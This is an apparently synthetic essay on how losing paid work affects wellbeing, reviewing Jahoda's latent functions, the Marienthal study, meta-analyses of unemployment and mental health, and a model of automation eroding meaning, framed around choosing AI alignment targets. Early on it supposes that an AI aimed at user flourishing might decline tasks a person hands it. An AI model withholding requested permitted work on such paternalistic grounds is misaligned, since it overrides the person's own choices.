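# Human wellbeing without paid work, and what aligned AI should preserve

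## Paid work, wellbeing and the question for AI

In a post-labor economy, machines do most of the production and employers don't need most people as paid workers. No country has such an economy, but people now take the idea seriously because several AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at intellectual work in general, as engines did at lifting and hauling. If they succeed, the obvious loss is wages, and much of the debate is about how else people would get an income.

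Suppose something replaced the lost wages, such as a state payment or a share for everyone in the machines' profits. Income is the manifest function of work, but jobs also have what the social psychologist Marie Jahoda called latent functions: they structure time, bring social contact, give people a collective purpose and a status, and keep them active. Would people miss these things or find them elsewhere? And if AI took them away, should an AI built to serve people try to protect them?

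Money alone may not be enough for people to live well without paid work. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson distinguishes life satisfaction from a sense of meaning. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling a small income adds about as much satisfaction as doubling a large one, and she finds no clear level at which the gains stop. Across countries, the correlation between income and life satisfaction is about 0.8. But when the Gallup World Poll asked people in 132 nations whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor nations were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener attributed this to religion, because the negative link with income disappeared once they accounted for religiosity. So wealth probably doesn't take away people's sense of meaning, but it doesn't seem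 to add much to it either. These comparisons between countries can't show what happens to a particular person whose wage is replaced by a monthly payment.

Policy already depends on whether a job gives people more than its wage. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash to compensate people for lost jobs. If a job is worth only its wage, the same amount of cash should fully compensate for losing it. The public seems to agree with Sperling. In a US poll, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on people without work. But this is an opinion, and most people who hold it have never lived without needing a wage.

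Even the assumption that people would keep an income is optimistic. Stevenson notes that in Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per head grew while real wages stagnated or barely rose. Many workers spent their whole careers without benefiting from the new machines.

For AI developers, the question concerns the alignment target, which is the goal or standard they train or instruct a system to serve. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings has in effect made user approval the target, while one that trains it to follow a written set of principles has chosen those principles. If a system can run most of a person's affairs and its target is to do whatever the person asks, it will take over every task the person hands to it. Its developers might instead choose the person's flourishing, meaning a life that goes well as a whole, including health, relationships, purpose and agency as well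 as feeling good. Agency here means the power to choose and change one's own situation, including whether to work. A system with that target might sometimes have reason to leave a task with the person, who might reasonably resent this. To choose sensibly between such targets, developers need some idea of what people lose when they stop working.

### Employment in late 2026

Mass worklessness is currently hypothetical. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Euro area unemployment was 6.6% in October, up from 6.3% a year earlier, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026).

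There are signs that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, mostly because firms hired fewer young workers into those occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper calls this a descriptive indicator rather than a causal estimate. That caution is justified because the pattern weakens after controlling for education, and some of the trends diverged before generative AI arrived.

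In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey and found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. This result and the payroll result could both be true. If a graduate fails to get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment is lower in an exposed occupation, but the graduate is not unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the payroll pattern is weaker in national surveys, so part of the disagreement may come from the data.

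The larger totals are harder to interpret. The US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to a study that Irwin and Brown describe. But the researchers think higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

### Who is without work

Statisticians use "unemployed" more narrowly than most people do. Under the international definition that Eurostat applies, an unemployed person has no job, has actively looked for one in the last four weeks and could start within the next two weeks. Everyone else without a job is out of the labor force, including most retirees, students and homemakers. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.9 million unemployed people in the US and 105.3 million out of the labor force, of whom only 5.5 million wanted a job.

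One consequence is that unemployment can fall without anybody finding work. Over the year to November 2026, the number of unemployed Americans fell by about 0.9 million, but the number with jobs also slipped, from 163.8 to 163.6 million, while the number out of the labor force grew by 2.2 million. Retirement may well account for much of that growth. Still, the headline rate would be a poor warning sign of a post-labor economy, because official unemployment would be zero if machines did everything and people had given up looking for work.

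Retirees have left work at the end of a career, usually with a pension or savings. Most are out of the labor force, though a retired teacher who tutors two afternoons a week for pay counts as employed. Other people don't need to earn, such as big lottery winners, heirs and some spouses of high earners. Labor statistics don't have a separate category for them, because surveys record whether people work, not whether they have to. A lottery winner who keeps the old job counts as employed. Unconditional cash transfers, which people receive without having to work or spend the money in a set way, partly free them from the need to earn, to a degree that depends on the amount and how long the transfers last.

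None of these groups is a small-scale model of a post-labor economy. Unemployed people want a job and are often short of money. They also live under a norm to work, the shared expectation that able adults should have a job. Retirees have reached an age at which that expectation no longer applies. Someone who lost their job to AI but received a full replacement income would resemble the unemployed in not having chosen to stop working, and a comfortable retiree in being able to pay the bills. We don't know whether other people would still expect them to work.

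### What surveys measure

"Are people happy without work?" is several questions that can have different answers. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of a set of guidelines for national statistical offices, distinguishes three components of how people experience and judge their own lives.

Evaluative wellbeing, or life satisfaction, is how people judge their life overall. The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Respondents are meant to give a considered judgment rather than report their mood. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends this question for surveys that have room for only one.

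Affective wellbeing is how people feel from moment to moment. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" The question covers a single day because people recall feelings best over short periods. Because yesterday may have been unusual for any one respondent, the OECD advises using its own set of "yesterday" questions only in surveys of at least 2,000 people. Time-use diaries are better still. Respondents list what they did and rate each episode from very unpleasant to very pleasant, so researchers can see whether a day without work is more pleasant and which hours account for the difference.

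Eudaimonic wellbeing is the sense that one's life has purpose, growth and self-direction. A typical survey question is to what extent people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD warns against asking it in a context that makes respondents think of achievements in one domain, such as work. An unemployed person who has just answered ten questions about job hunting, for example, may give a lower rating than they would have at the start of the interview.

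Mental health overlaps with all of this but is measured separately. Screening questionnaires are designed to detect bad states that persist. In one of them, the four-item PHQ-4, respondents report how often in the last two weeks they have been bothered by problems such as "feeling down, depressed or hopeless". Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 3 or more on the two depression items marks someone as at risk of depression, though it is not a diagnosis, and a single sad day would not be enough to reach it.

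The same person can score low on one measure of wellbeing and high on another. The parent of a newborn may have had a wretched day yesterday and still give the "worthwhile" question a 10. So a study that finds jobless people "just as happy" may accurately describe how their days feel without showing how they judge their lives.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results to an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose that workers average 7 on life satisfaction and non-workers 6, and that the standard deviation in both groups is 2. Then

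*d* = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5.

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, an effect of *d* = 0.5 means that about 69% of workers score above the non-workers' average. The figure would be about 58% at *d* = 0.2, and 50% if the groups did not differ. An effect of 0.5 is large enough to matter a lot across a population, but it doesn't predict individual satisfaction well. In a randomly chosen pair of one worker and one non-worker, the non-worker will be more satisfied about 36% of the time.

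### Why workers and non-workers are hard to compare

The easiest study to run is a cross-section, which surveys many people once and compares those who have jobs with those who don't. This comparison can be badly misleading because unhappy or ill people are more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones, a problem researchers call selection.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. A factory has 100 workers. Twenty are depressed and rate their lives at 5, and the other eighty rate theirs at 8. Over a year, ten of the depressed workers and eight of the others lose their jobs. Assume that losing a job changes nobody's score. The eighteen unemployed now average 6.3, and the eighty-two who kept their jobs average 7.6. A cross-sectional study would find a gap of 1.3 points, and readers might well attribute it to unemployment, although job loss caused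 none of it.

Selection can also make life without work look better than it is. People with plenty of money find it easier to quit, and they tend to be more satisfied anyway. Researchers can adjust for health, wealth and other differences, but only those the survey measured.

A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly, often every year, and compares each person's answers with their earlier ones. In the invented factory it would get the right result, since none of the eighteen changed. But it can't rule out the effect of some other change at about the same time. If a worker becomes depressed in March and the firm dismisses them in June, the panel will record a fall in life satisfaction around a job loss that did not cause it.

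Natural experiments deal with this by using an outside event that changes people's situation for reasons unrelated to their wellbeing. If the whole factory closes, all 100 workers lose their jobs, whether they are depressed or cheerful. Their average is 7.4, the same as at a similar factory that stayed open, so the false gap disappears. Lottery draws do the same for wealth, and changes in the pension age can do it for retirement. The method depends on the event being unrelated to the people it affects. Workers who see a closure coming may leave early, and those with the best prospects probably go first. A closure can also hurt a whole town's economy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of the local decline. Lottery studies include only people who buy tickets, who may differ from those who don't.

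In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by lot, so that with enough participants the groups are alike on average in everything, including things nobody thought to measure. This is the best protection against selection. But it would be unethical to dismiss people at random to see how they cope, so trials give people cash, a job or shorter hours instead. The effects of getting a job after months without one may not be equal and opposite to those of losing one after twenty years. Most trials are also temporary, and participants know this, so someone guaranteed money for only two years has good reason not to resign.

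Researchers often pool many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their effect sizes. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not correct for selection, so combining fifty cross-sectional studies with the factory example's selection problem would give a precise but biased estimate.

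## Theories of what work provides besides income

The best-known theory of what a job provides besides pay grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna. The village existed because of its textile factory, whose closure in 1929 affected nearly every family. When a team of psychologists arrived from Vienna more than two years later, only one family in five had a member in regular work, three-quarters depended on unemployment payments, and the average income was about a quarter of a normal wage.

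*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (published in German in 1933), describes how the research team tried to combine statistics with close observation of daily life. One researcher lived in the village for about six weeks in the winter of 1931–32, and others came and went until May. They were all meant to take part in village life as well as observe it, so the team handed out second-hand clothes, taught a course in dress patterns and ran a free doctors' surgery. They compiled files on all 478 families, took down 62 life histories, collected 80 sheets on which people recorded how they had spent a day, and went through the records of the library, the newspapers and the clubs.

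Those records are probably the best evidence in the book, because they begin before the closure and don't rely on anyone's memory. People read less and argued less about politics, even though they had far more time for both. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had dropped its borrowing charge and acquired more books. The Social Democrats' serious daily paper lost 60% of its subscribers, despite a special rate for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, although it cost more than twice as much.

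The men in particular seemed to lose their sense of time. Watching unseen from a window, the researchers counted how often people stopped as they walked down the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. One man's entry for the late morning reads, "In the meantime midday comes around." Jahoda and her co-authors called this leisure a "tragic gift". The women had no paid work either, but running their households filled the day.

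The team also sorted families by attitude. They judged 23% to be unbroken, meaning that these families still made plans and looked for work. Another 70% were resigned. They kept the home and children in order but expected nothing. The remaining 7% were broken, either in despair or apathetic. These percentages are uncertain because the team classified only the hundred neediest families in detail and extrapolated to the rest of the village from general impressions. Lazarsfeld admitted in 1971 that their sampling had probably never been very good. About sixty people, most of them under forty, had also emigrated, so some of the villagers most able to cope may already have left.

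A bigger problem is that people became idle and poor at the same time. In an introduction to the English edition, the sociologist Christian Fleck reports that unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per person (adjusted for household size), while broken families had between 19 and 25. So lack of money could explain much of what the researchers saw.

Two families in the book suggest that lack of money doesn't explain everything. Each was a couple with two children, a garden plot and about one schilling per person per day. In one, the husband had sent off 130 job applications in a year without a reply, and now spent half the day in bed. In the other, the husband held a political post, neighbours kept coming to him for advice, and he found life quite bearable. He still had his standing and reasons to get up, despite losing his wage. But these are only two families, and he may just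 have been more cheerful by nature.

Many of the researchers were socialists committed to meaningful work, according to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020). The historian Charles Clavey argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* (2019) that later readers largely overlooked the study's political origins. But the result doesn't look like wishful thinking, because political activists at the time expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, and the team found the workers too weary to read the newspaper.

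### Jahoda, Fryer and Warr

Half a century later, in *Employment and Unemployment*, Jahoda (1982) built a general model from what she had seen in Marienthal and elsewhere. In it, people take jobs for the money but also get the five latent functions, which nobody planned. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) explains the mechanism she had in mind for each function.

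Time structure matters because institutions have told people where to be and when since kindergarten. Most people never learn to organise their days alone, so their days lose structure when the timetable disappears. Activity matters for a similar reason. Jahoda thought that people drift into idleness unless someone else sets them goals. A job also brings regular contact with people outside the family, which broadens a person's horizons even if family life is good. Collective purpose is the feeling of being useful to others as part of a larger effort, such as keeping a town's trains running. Work also provides status, since nearly any job earns more respect than having none.

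Jahoda regarded these five functions as needs, so that people who go without them will suffer psychologically. She accepted that hobbies, volunteering and religion supply some of what a job does, but thought that only employment supplies all five in sufficient amounts and regularly enough. Her view has the uncomfortable implication that almost any job is better than unemployment.

The argument about time structure is weaker than it seems. If people can't organise their days because schools and employers have always done it for them, children who grew up with more practice might manage perfectly well. Jahoda believed that the needs themselves were "deep seated" and existed in pre-modern societies too. That could be true even if we have only recently come to depend on employers to meet them.

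The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda had underrated money. In his agency restriction account, as Chan and colleagues describe it, unemployed people suffer mainly because financial strain limits what they can do and stops them from planning for the future. On this view, the men standing around in Marienthal might have used their time differently if they could still have afforded their weekly trips to Vienna.

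Peter Warr's vitamin model lists nine features of a person's surroundings, similar to Jahoda's functions, that protect mental health whether or not the person has a job (summarised in Bähr, Batinic and Collischon, 2022, *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*). A shortage of any of them does harm. Large amounts can keep helping, make no further difference or become harmful, depending on the feature, much as extra vitamin C does little for a healthy person while too much vitamin A is poisonous. For example, a call-centre worker whose software times every break may have too much structure.

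The theories disagree most clearly about what would happen if income were no longer a problem. Suppose that software replaces a bookkeeper, who then receives the full salary for life:

- Jahoda's model predicts that the bookkeeper's mental health will get worse anyway, because the five latent functions have gone and hobbies won't fully replace them.
- Fryer's account predicts little harm, provided that the money is secure. If a new government could cancel the payments after any election, the bookkeeper still couldn't plan ahead, and Fryer would expect trouble even at full pay.
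- Warr's model makes no general prediction. The result depends on how much of each "vitamin" the job supplied and how much the new life supplies, so someone leaving a bad job could easily end up better off.

Paul and colleagues also predict from Jahoda's model that a universal basic income would reduce the supply of labor only slightly, because people work for much more than money. This doesn't quite follow, because the functions of work besides income are latent, meaning that people don't take jobs to get them. Someone might therefore resign happily and realize only a year later what they had lost.

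### What the surveys show

In 2001, the psychologists Creed and Macintyre compared how well the latent functions and financial strain predicted wellbeing in a survey of 248 unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor, followed by status, then time structure and collective purpose. Social contact and activity did not significantly improve the prediction. Because everyone in the sample was unemployed, the survey can show which unemployed people fare worst, but not what they lost when they lost their jobs.

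Paul and colleagues' meta-analysis used much more data, pooling 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019. Of these, 46 compared groups with different employment status, 88 related the functions to mental health, and some did both. In most of the studies, respondents rated several statements about each function. "Status" therefore means how valued people feel, and the income measure captures how free they are from financial strain rather than what they earn.

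Employed people reported more of every function than unemployed people did. The middle columns below give Paul and colleagues' estimates, and the last column is the product of those estimates.

| Function | Gap between employed and unemployed (*d*) | Weight in predicting mental health | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Income (manifest function) | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
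| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The gap in status is large. If scores follow a bell curve, about 83% of employed people feel more valued than the average unemployed person. The weights come from a regression that includes all six functions. If two people differ by one standard deviation in time structure but are equal on the other five functions, the regression predicts a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in their mental health. Together, the six functions explain 19% of the variation in mental health between people, which is respectable for this kind of research. Other factors, presumably including temperament, illness and family, account for the rest.

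The last column gives a rough idea of how much each function contributes to the worse mental health of the unemployed. Income accounts for a little under a third of the total. If the weights were causal, fully replacing lost income would remove about a third of the harm that comes through these six functions.

That would count against both Jahoda and Fryer. Jahoda thought that modern welfare states had made the financial harm of unemployment fairly minor, and Paul and colleagues conclude that she was wrong. Fryer thought that money was the main problem, and he has a reasonable reply. Lack of money can also make people feel worthless and keep them at home, and a regression that holds status and activity constant leaves out these indirect effects.

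We don't know whether the weights are causal. Even where a study had followed people over time, Paul and colleagues used only one round of answers. Depressed people may well describe their days as empty and themselves as useless whether or not they have a job, which would produce the same correlations. The survey that Bähr and colleagues analysed has the same problem. Among 9,303 people in Germany in 2020, differences in the six functions accounted for about 70% of the statistical link between unemployment and several measures of health and wellbeing. This fits Jahoda's model, but it would also fit if people who feel bad answer every question more negatively.

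Better evidence comes from six rounds of interviews that began with 1,061 participants. Bähr and colleagues report that participants who found jobs gained latent functions, and that these gains reduced their distress. Their sense of competence also rose, and Paul and colleagues suggest adding competence to the model as a sixth latent function.

The ranking of the functions may also depend on the questionnaire. The correlation between status and mental health is 0.44 on one of the two most popular scales and 0.17 on the other, so the scales probably don't measure the same thing. Paul and colleagues also found some signs of publication bias, although the average effects remained significant after they corrected for it. Most of the studies come from Australia, North America and western Europe, and the results may not apply in places where fewer people have formal jobs.

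### Homemakers, students and retirees

If employment is the only reliable source of the latent functions, people who have no job and aren't looking for one should lack them too. This makes people out of the labor force a better test of Jahoda's claim than the unemployed, who differ from workers in many other ways.

Paul and colleagues found that students had only slightly less of the latent functions overall than employed people did (*d* = 0.18), mainly because they had less time structure and collective purpose. The gap for homemakers was 0.25 and not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.62, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the gap for unemployed people (0.61).

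Retirees were almost as deprived of the latent functions as unemployed people, and had only slightly more of them in direct comparisons (*d* = 0.17). Their overall gap with workers was 0.70. They had much less social contact (1.05) and activity (0.97) than workers, and less collective purpose (0.56). But Paul and colleagues excluded people who are too ill to work and those who have given up looking, because their needs were probably going unmet.

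Paul and colleagues think these results support Jahoda more than they seem to. They argue that education prepares people for work and resembles it, and that many modern homemakers are on parental leave with a job to go back to. The point about parental leave is plausible, but the one about education seems to me to count against Jahoda. A university gives students deadlines, classmates and some standing without employing them, as an alternative source of the latent functions would. If every alternative counts as an offshoot of employment, no evidence could refute Jahoda's claim.

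Volunteering may also provide some of work's latent functions. Bähr and colleagues cite two longitudinal studies in which it increased collective purpose and social contact in Germany, and time structure and activity in the UK. The studies show that people can gain these benefits without a wage, but not that volunteering provides enough of them to replace a job.

Status follows a different pattern from the other functions. Retirees reported only slightly less of it than workers did (a gap of 0.16), while the gap between unemployed people and workers was 0.94. Retirees don't have jobs either, so the lack of a job can't explain why unemployed people feel so little valued. The norm that people should work is a more likely explanation. The functions retirees lack most, contact and activity, have the smallest weights in the regression, which may be one reason so many retirees are doing fine.

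### Whether social contact matters

Chan and colleagues argue that social contact is not an independent benefit of having a job, although many people would say colleagues are among the things they'd miss most about work. In surveys across Europe, unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some are more likely than workers to be in the most sociable category. They take part less in clubs and costly outings, but this seems to be largely because they are short of money. Their friends are also more often jobless, perhaps because unemployed people avoid those who might look down on them.

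Poverty can't be the whole explanation. In Marienthal, clubs and political parties cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing, and most still lost members. In Paul and colleagues' data, retirees were under much less financial strain than the unemployed but had even less social contact, though age and widowhood may account for some of this. Jahoda was also interested in contact with people one meets through work and wouldn't otherwise have chosen, which is not quite the same as seeing plenty of friends and family.

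The evidence that people have less social contact when they stop working is stronger than the evidence that this does them much harm. Creed and Macintyre found no separate effect of contact on wellbeing, and its weight in the meta-analysis is only 0.05. These results may understate the importance of contact, because people feel valued and useful largely through dealing with others, so holding status and purpose constant removes much of contact's effect. A retired nurse may miss having patients and colleagues who rely on her more than she misses chatting in the canteen, and researchers would probably record that as purpose on a questionnaire.

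### Losing the meaning before the job

All of these theories describe benefits of work that people lose when they stop working. *Replaceable but Employed*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), shows how automation could take one of them away while people still have their jobs. In his model, workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own performance makes. Once a machine can do the task, the output is as useful as before but no longer depends on the worker, so the second source of meaning shrinks even if the employer never uses the machine.

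An invented example shows why this could also put people out of work. A translator is willing to work for $140 a day because making a difference is worth another $40 a day to them. If their work made no difference, they would want $180. A machine that translates equally well costs $150 a day to run, which is more than the translator's pay. But once the machine exists, the translator's work no longer makes a difference, and the employer has to pay $180 to keep them. The machine's developer can then charge almost $30 a day on top of the running cost and still be cheaper than the translator.

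Society is $10 a day worse off in this example, because a job that used to cost $140 (counting what the translator got out of it) now uses $150 of resources. The developer still profits, partly from the meaning the invention destroyed. Gans concludes that developers may have a particular incentive to automate meaningful, lower-paid tasks. If an old contract fixes the translator's wage, the employer doesn't have to pay more, and the translator bears the loss, up to the point where quitting would be better. Workers at firms that never adopt the machine can also lose, and nobody compensates them.

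In an earlier version of the paper, Gans emphasised publicity. A developer might gain by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration could make human work seem less valuable even if the machine's output doesn't improve.

This model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on how much people care about being irreplaceable. Plenty of workers know that a colleague could do their job just as well, and many of them still seem to find the work meaningful. Researchers could test the idea by asking people in one occupation how meaningful they find their work, before and after the arrival of a machine that can convincingly do it, and comparing their answers with those of people in an occupation that machines can't yet do.

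If Gans is right, the problem would extend to unpaid work. Someone who loses a job to AI might find structure and company by volunteering at a food bank or tutoring children. But if an AI system could run the food bank and teach the children just as well, the volunteer would have the same reason as the translator to wonder what difference they were making.

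## Surveys and records that follow people through job loss

Most of the surveys behind these theories collected data from each person only once, so selection may explain part of their results. Several teams have pooled studies that follow the same people into and out of jobs.

### How large the harm is

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 cross-sectional and 87 longitudinal studies. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.51). They were also about twice as likely to have psychological problems (34% compared with 16%), though about two-thirds of them had none.

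This is mostly a comparison between different people. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) reports that Paul and Moser found a much smaller increase in symptoms among people who moved from a job into unemployment (*d* = 0.19). The 2022 paper's own meta-analysis covers 29 studies from developed economies that each collected data more than once. The overall gap in wellbeing was 0.32, with 0.25 for life satisfaction and 0.22 for mental health. Many of these estimates still compare unemployed people with workers, year by year. In the few samples that measured how much people changed, unemployment lowered wellbeing by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.28. A drop of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 40th percentile.

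None of the 29 studies measured eudaimonic wellbeing. So this literature contains a lot of evidence about distress and satisfaction, but almost none about whether people's lives lose purpose when they lose their jobs.

Unemployment seems to hurt men more than women. In the samples that reported the sexes separately, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.72 for men and 0.48 for women. But an earlier meta-analysis found that unemployed women had slightly worse mental health than unemployed men. *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit* (Paul, Zechmann and Moser, 2016), a German review of the psychological effects of job loss, points out that both results could be true if men benefit more from having a job.

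Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, report less alarming results. Of the 327 estimates they collected from 65 articles, 58% showed significant harm to health or wellbeing, and nearly all the rest showed no significant effect. The average correlation was only −0.033, less than half the size of a small effect by a common rule of thumb.

This makes the harm look smaller than it is, because a correlation shrinks when one of the two groups is small. If 5% of a sample is unemployed, a gap of *d* = 0.25 produces a correlation of only about 0.05. By the same arithmetic, Picchio and Ubaldi's average corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.15 across all their outcomes, which include doctor visits and body mass index, and to about 0.2 for mental health alone. That is close to what Gedikli and colleagues found. The estimates also move closer to zero when researchers use methods designed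 to deal with selection, which is a more serious challenge.

### Distress as a cause of unemployment

*Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health* (Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues, 2013) tested both effects together, using nine annual rounds of an Australian household survey with 7,176 adults aged 20 to 55 at the start. It used each year's mental health to predict whether people would be unemployed at the next interview, and each year's employment status to predict their mental health a year later. It found both effects. They were about equally strong among women, but among men poor mental health predicted unemployment better than unemployment predicted poor mental health.

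Gedikli and colleagues ran a similar analysis on pooled data and also found that the effect of wellbeing on later unemployment was larger than the reverse effect. Paul and Moser had concluded that this selection into unemployment exists but is weak.

The newer results do less to weaken the case that unemployment harms mental health than they seem to. Only 1,018 of the Australians were ever unemployed at an interview, and 69% of those were unemployed at just one. So most were no longer unemployed by the time the survey measured their "later" mental health. The model largely tests whether harm lasts a year, and it would miss much of the distress people feel while they are unemployed. Paul and Moser were better placed to detect that distress because they looked at people as they moved into and out of jobs. Mental health got worse when people lost a job and improved when they found one.

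Selection inflates the gap in distress between unemployed and employed people. Paul, Zechmann and Moser report that people who went on to lose their jobs were already more distressed than colleagues who kept theirs. If machines replaced nearly everyone, workers would lose their jobs whether or not they were already distressed. The within-person change of around a quarter of a standard deviation is therefore a better starting point for thinking about a post-labor economy than the gap of half a standard deviation between groups.

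### Long spells and lasting scars

The evidence suggests that people only partly get used to being unemployed. Among people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.76, which drops to 0.53 without two estimates that they derived from regression coefficients. Paul and Moser estimated the gap at different durations and found that distress rose steeply for about nine months. In the second year it settled somewhat below its peak, but clearly above the level among workers. There are signs that it rises again after two and a half years, but few studies include people who have been unemployed for that long. Picchio and Ubaldi, however, found that short and long spells damaged health about equally.

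Some of the apparent effect of how long people are unemployed must be selection. Paul, Zechmann and Moser note that people who stayed unemployed were more distressed from the beginning than those who later found work. As the less distressed people leave for jobs, average distress among those still unemployed rises, even if no individual becomes more distressed.

The levelling-off in the second year is also ambiguous. The psychologists Peter Warr and Paul Jackson suggested that people may either develop interests outside the labor market that give them some autonomy and competence, or stop caring so much about having a job. People who stopped caring would be much like the resigned families of Marienthal. A distress questionnaire can't easily distinguish someone who has found a new pursuit from someone who has lowered their expectations.

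Researchers disagree about whether people recover fully once they have a job again. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped when people became unemployed and then rose again, but on average it did not return to its old level, even after they found work. This lasting effect is called scarring. Rauf argued against scarring in *Getting a Job, Again* (2021), while Eberl and colleagues argued for it in *Subjective Well-Being Scarring through Unemployment* (2023).

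Whether people seem to recover fully from job loss can depend on which earlier year researchers use for comparison. Suppose a worker rates her life 7.5 in a normal year, 7 the next year, when rumours of layoffs begin, 6 while unemployed and 7 in her next job. She has recovered completely compared with the year before the layoff, but she is still half a point below her rating from two years before it.

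Even if scarring is real, unemployment may not cause it directly. The new job may be worse than the old one, or feel less secure. VATT, a Finnish institute for economic research, reports in *Job displacement increases mortality risk* that the earnings of workers who lost their jobs never caught up with those of similar workers who hadn't, even if they found new work. Scarring caused by lower pay would tell us little about people who left work on a full income.

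### Separating lost income from other losses

Researchers usually try to isolate the non-financial harm by comparing employed and unemployed people with the same income. Suppose that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 1 point and halves household income, and that halving income lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points among people whose employment doesn't change. The method would then attribute 0.3 points to money and 0.7 to everything else. (These numbers are invented.)

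Studies like these tend to find that much of the harm remains after they account for income. Picchio and Ubaldi cite a 2019 paper by Nikolova and Ayhan, who found that most of the fall in life satisfaction had non-economic causes. That fits the rough calculation from the surveys of latent functions, in which money accounted for a little under a third of the harm, but I wouldn't put much weight on an exact share.

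One reason is that a single year's income understates the financial loss. Someone who expects to earn less for the rest of their career has lost much more than that year's drop in income, but the method counts their worry about future earnings as non-financial.

Insecurity may be a large part of the problem. Hannerz, Burr and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, followed 10,265 Danes on fixed-term contracts and 7,926 unemployed Danes for up to five years. They excluded anyone who had recently received psychiatric treatment or sickness benefits, and adjusted for family income. They expected the workers to do better, but the two groups were about equally likely to start taking psychiatric drugs (a ratio of 0.98) or to need hospital treatment for mood, anxiety or stress-related disorders (0.93, with a wide margin of error). Jahoda's theory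 predicts that people on fixed-term contracts should be much better off, because they have colleagues, a timetable and a job title. Fryer's theory could explain the similar results, because it emphasises the ability to plan ahead, which both groups lack. The study doesn't settle this, because it has no comparison group in permanent jobs and so can't show how harmful either situation is compared with a secure one.

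If money and security matter, generous unemployment benefits should reduce the harm. Consistent with this, Paul and Moser found that unemployment damaged mental health more in countries with weak unemployment protection, and also in poorer and more unequal countries. McKee-Ryan, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, pooled 104 studies and found that the level of benefits made no significant difference. Paul, Zechmann and Moser reply that this result pointed in the same direction as Paul and Moser's but rested on too few studies to be significant. They also cite research in which suicide rates rose less with mass unemployment in European countries with stronger social protection.

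Benefits probably help, but comparisons between countries are weak evidence of how they help. Paul, Zechmann and Moser suggest that countries with generous benefits may also run more programmes for the unemployed, which could supply some of the structure and activity that people lost with their jobs. Ordinary benefits are also usually lower than the old wage, temporary and conditional on looking for work, so we can't infer from them how the bookkeeper with a full salary for life would feel.

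### Plant closures and mass layoffs

Paul and Moser found that the effects of unemployment on mental health were only slightly weaker in studies of plant closures than in other studies. This suggests that selection does not explain most of the harm, because closures put people out of work largely regardless of their mental health.

The largest closure studies use death records, which don't depend on how people answer questionnaires. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used Danish registers that link every worker to a workplace and to hospital and death records. They identified 33,070 men with steady, full-time jobs at private firms whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002. The comparison group consisted of about 630,000 observations of men at plants that weren't shrinking.

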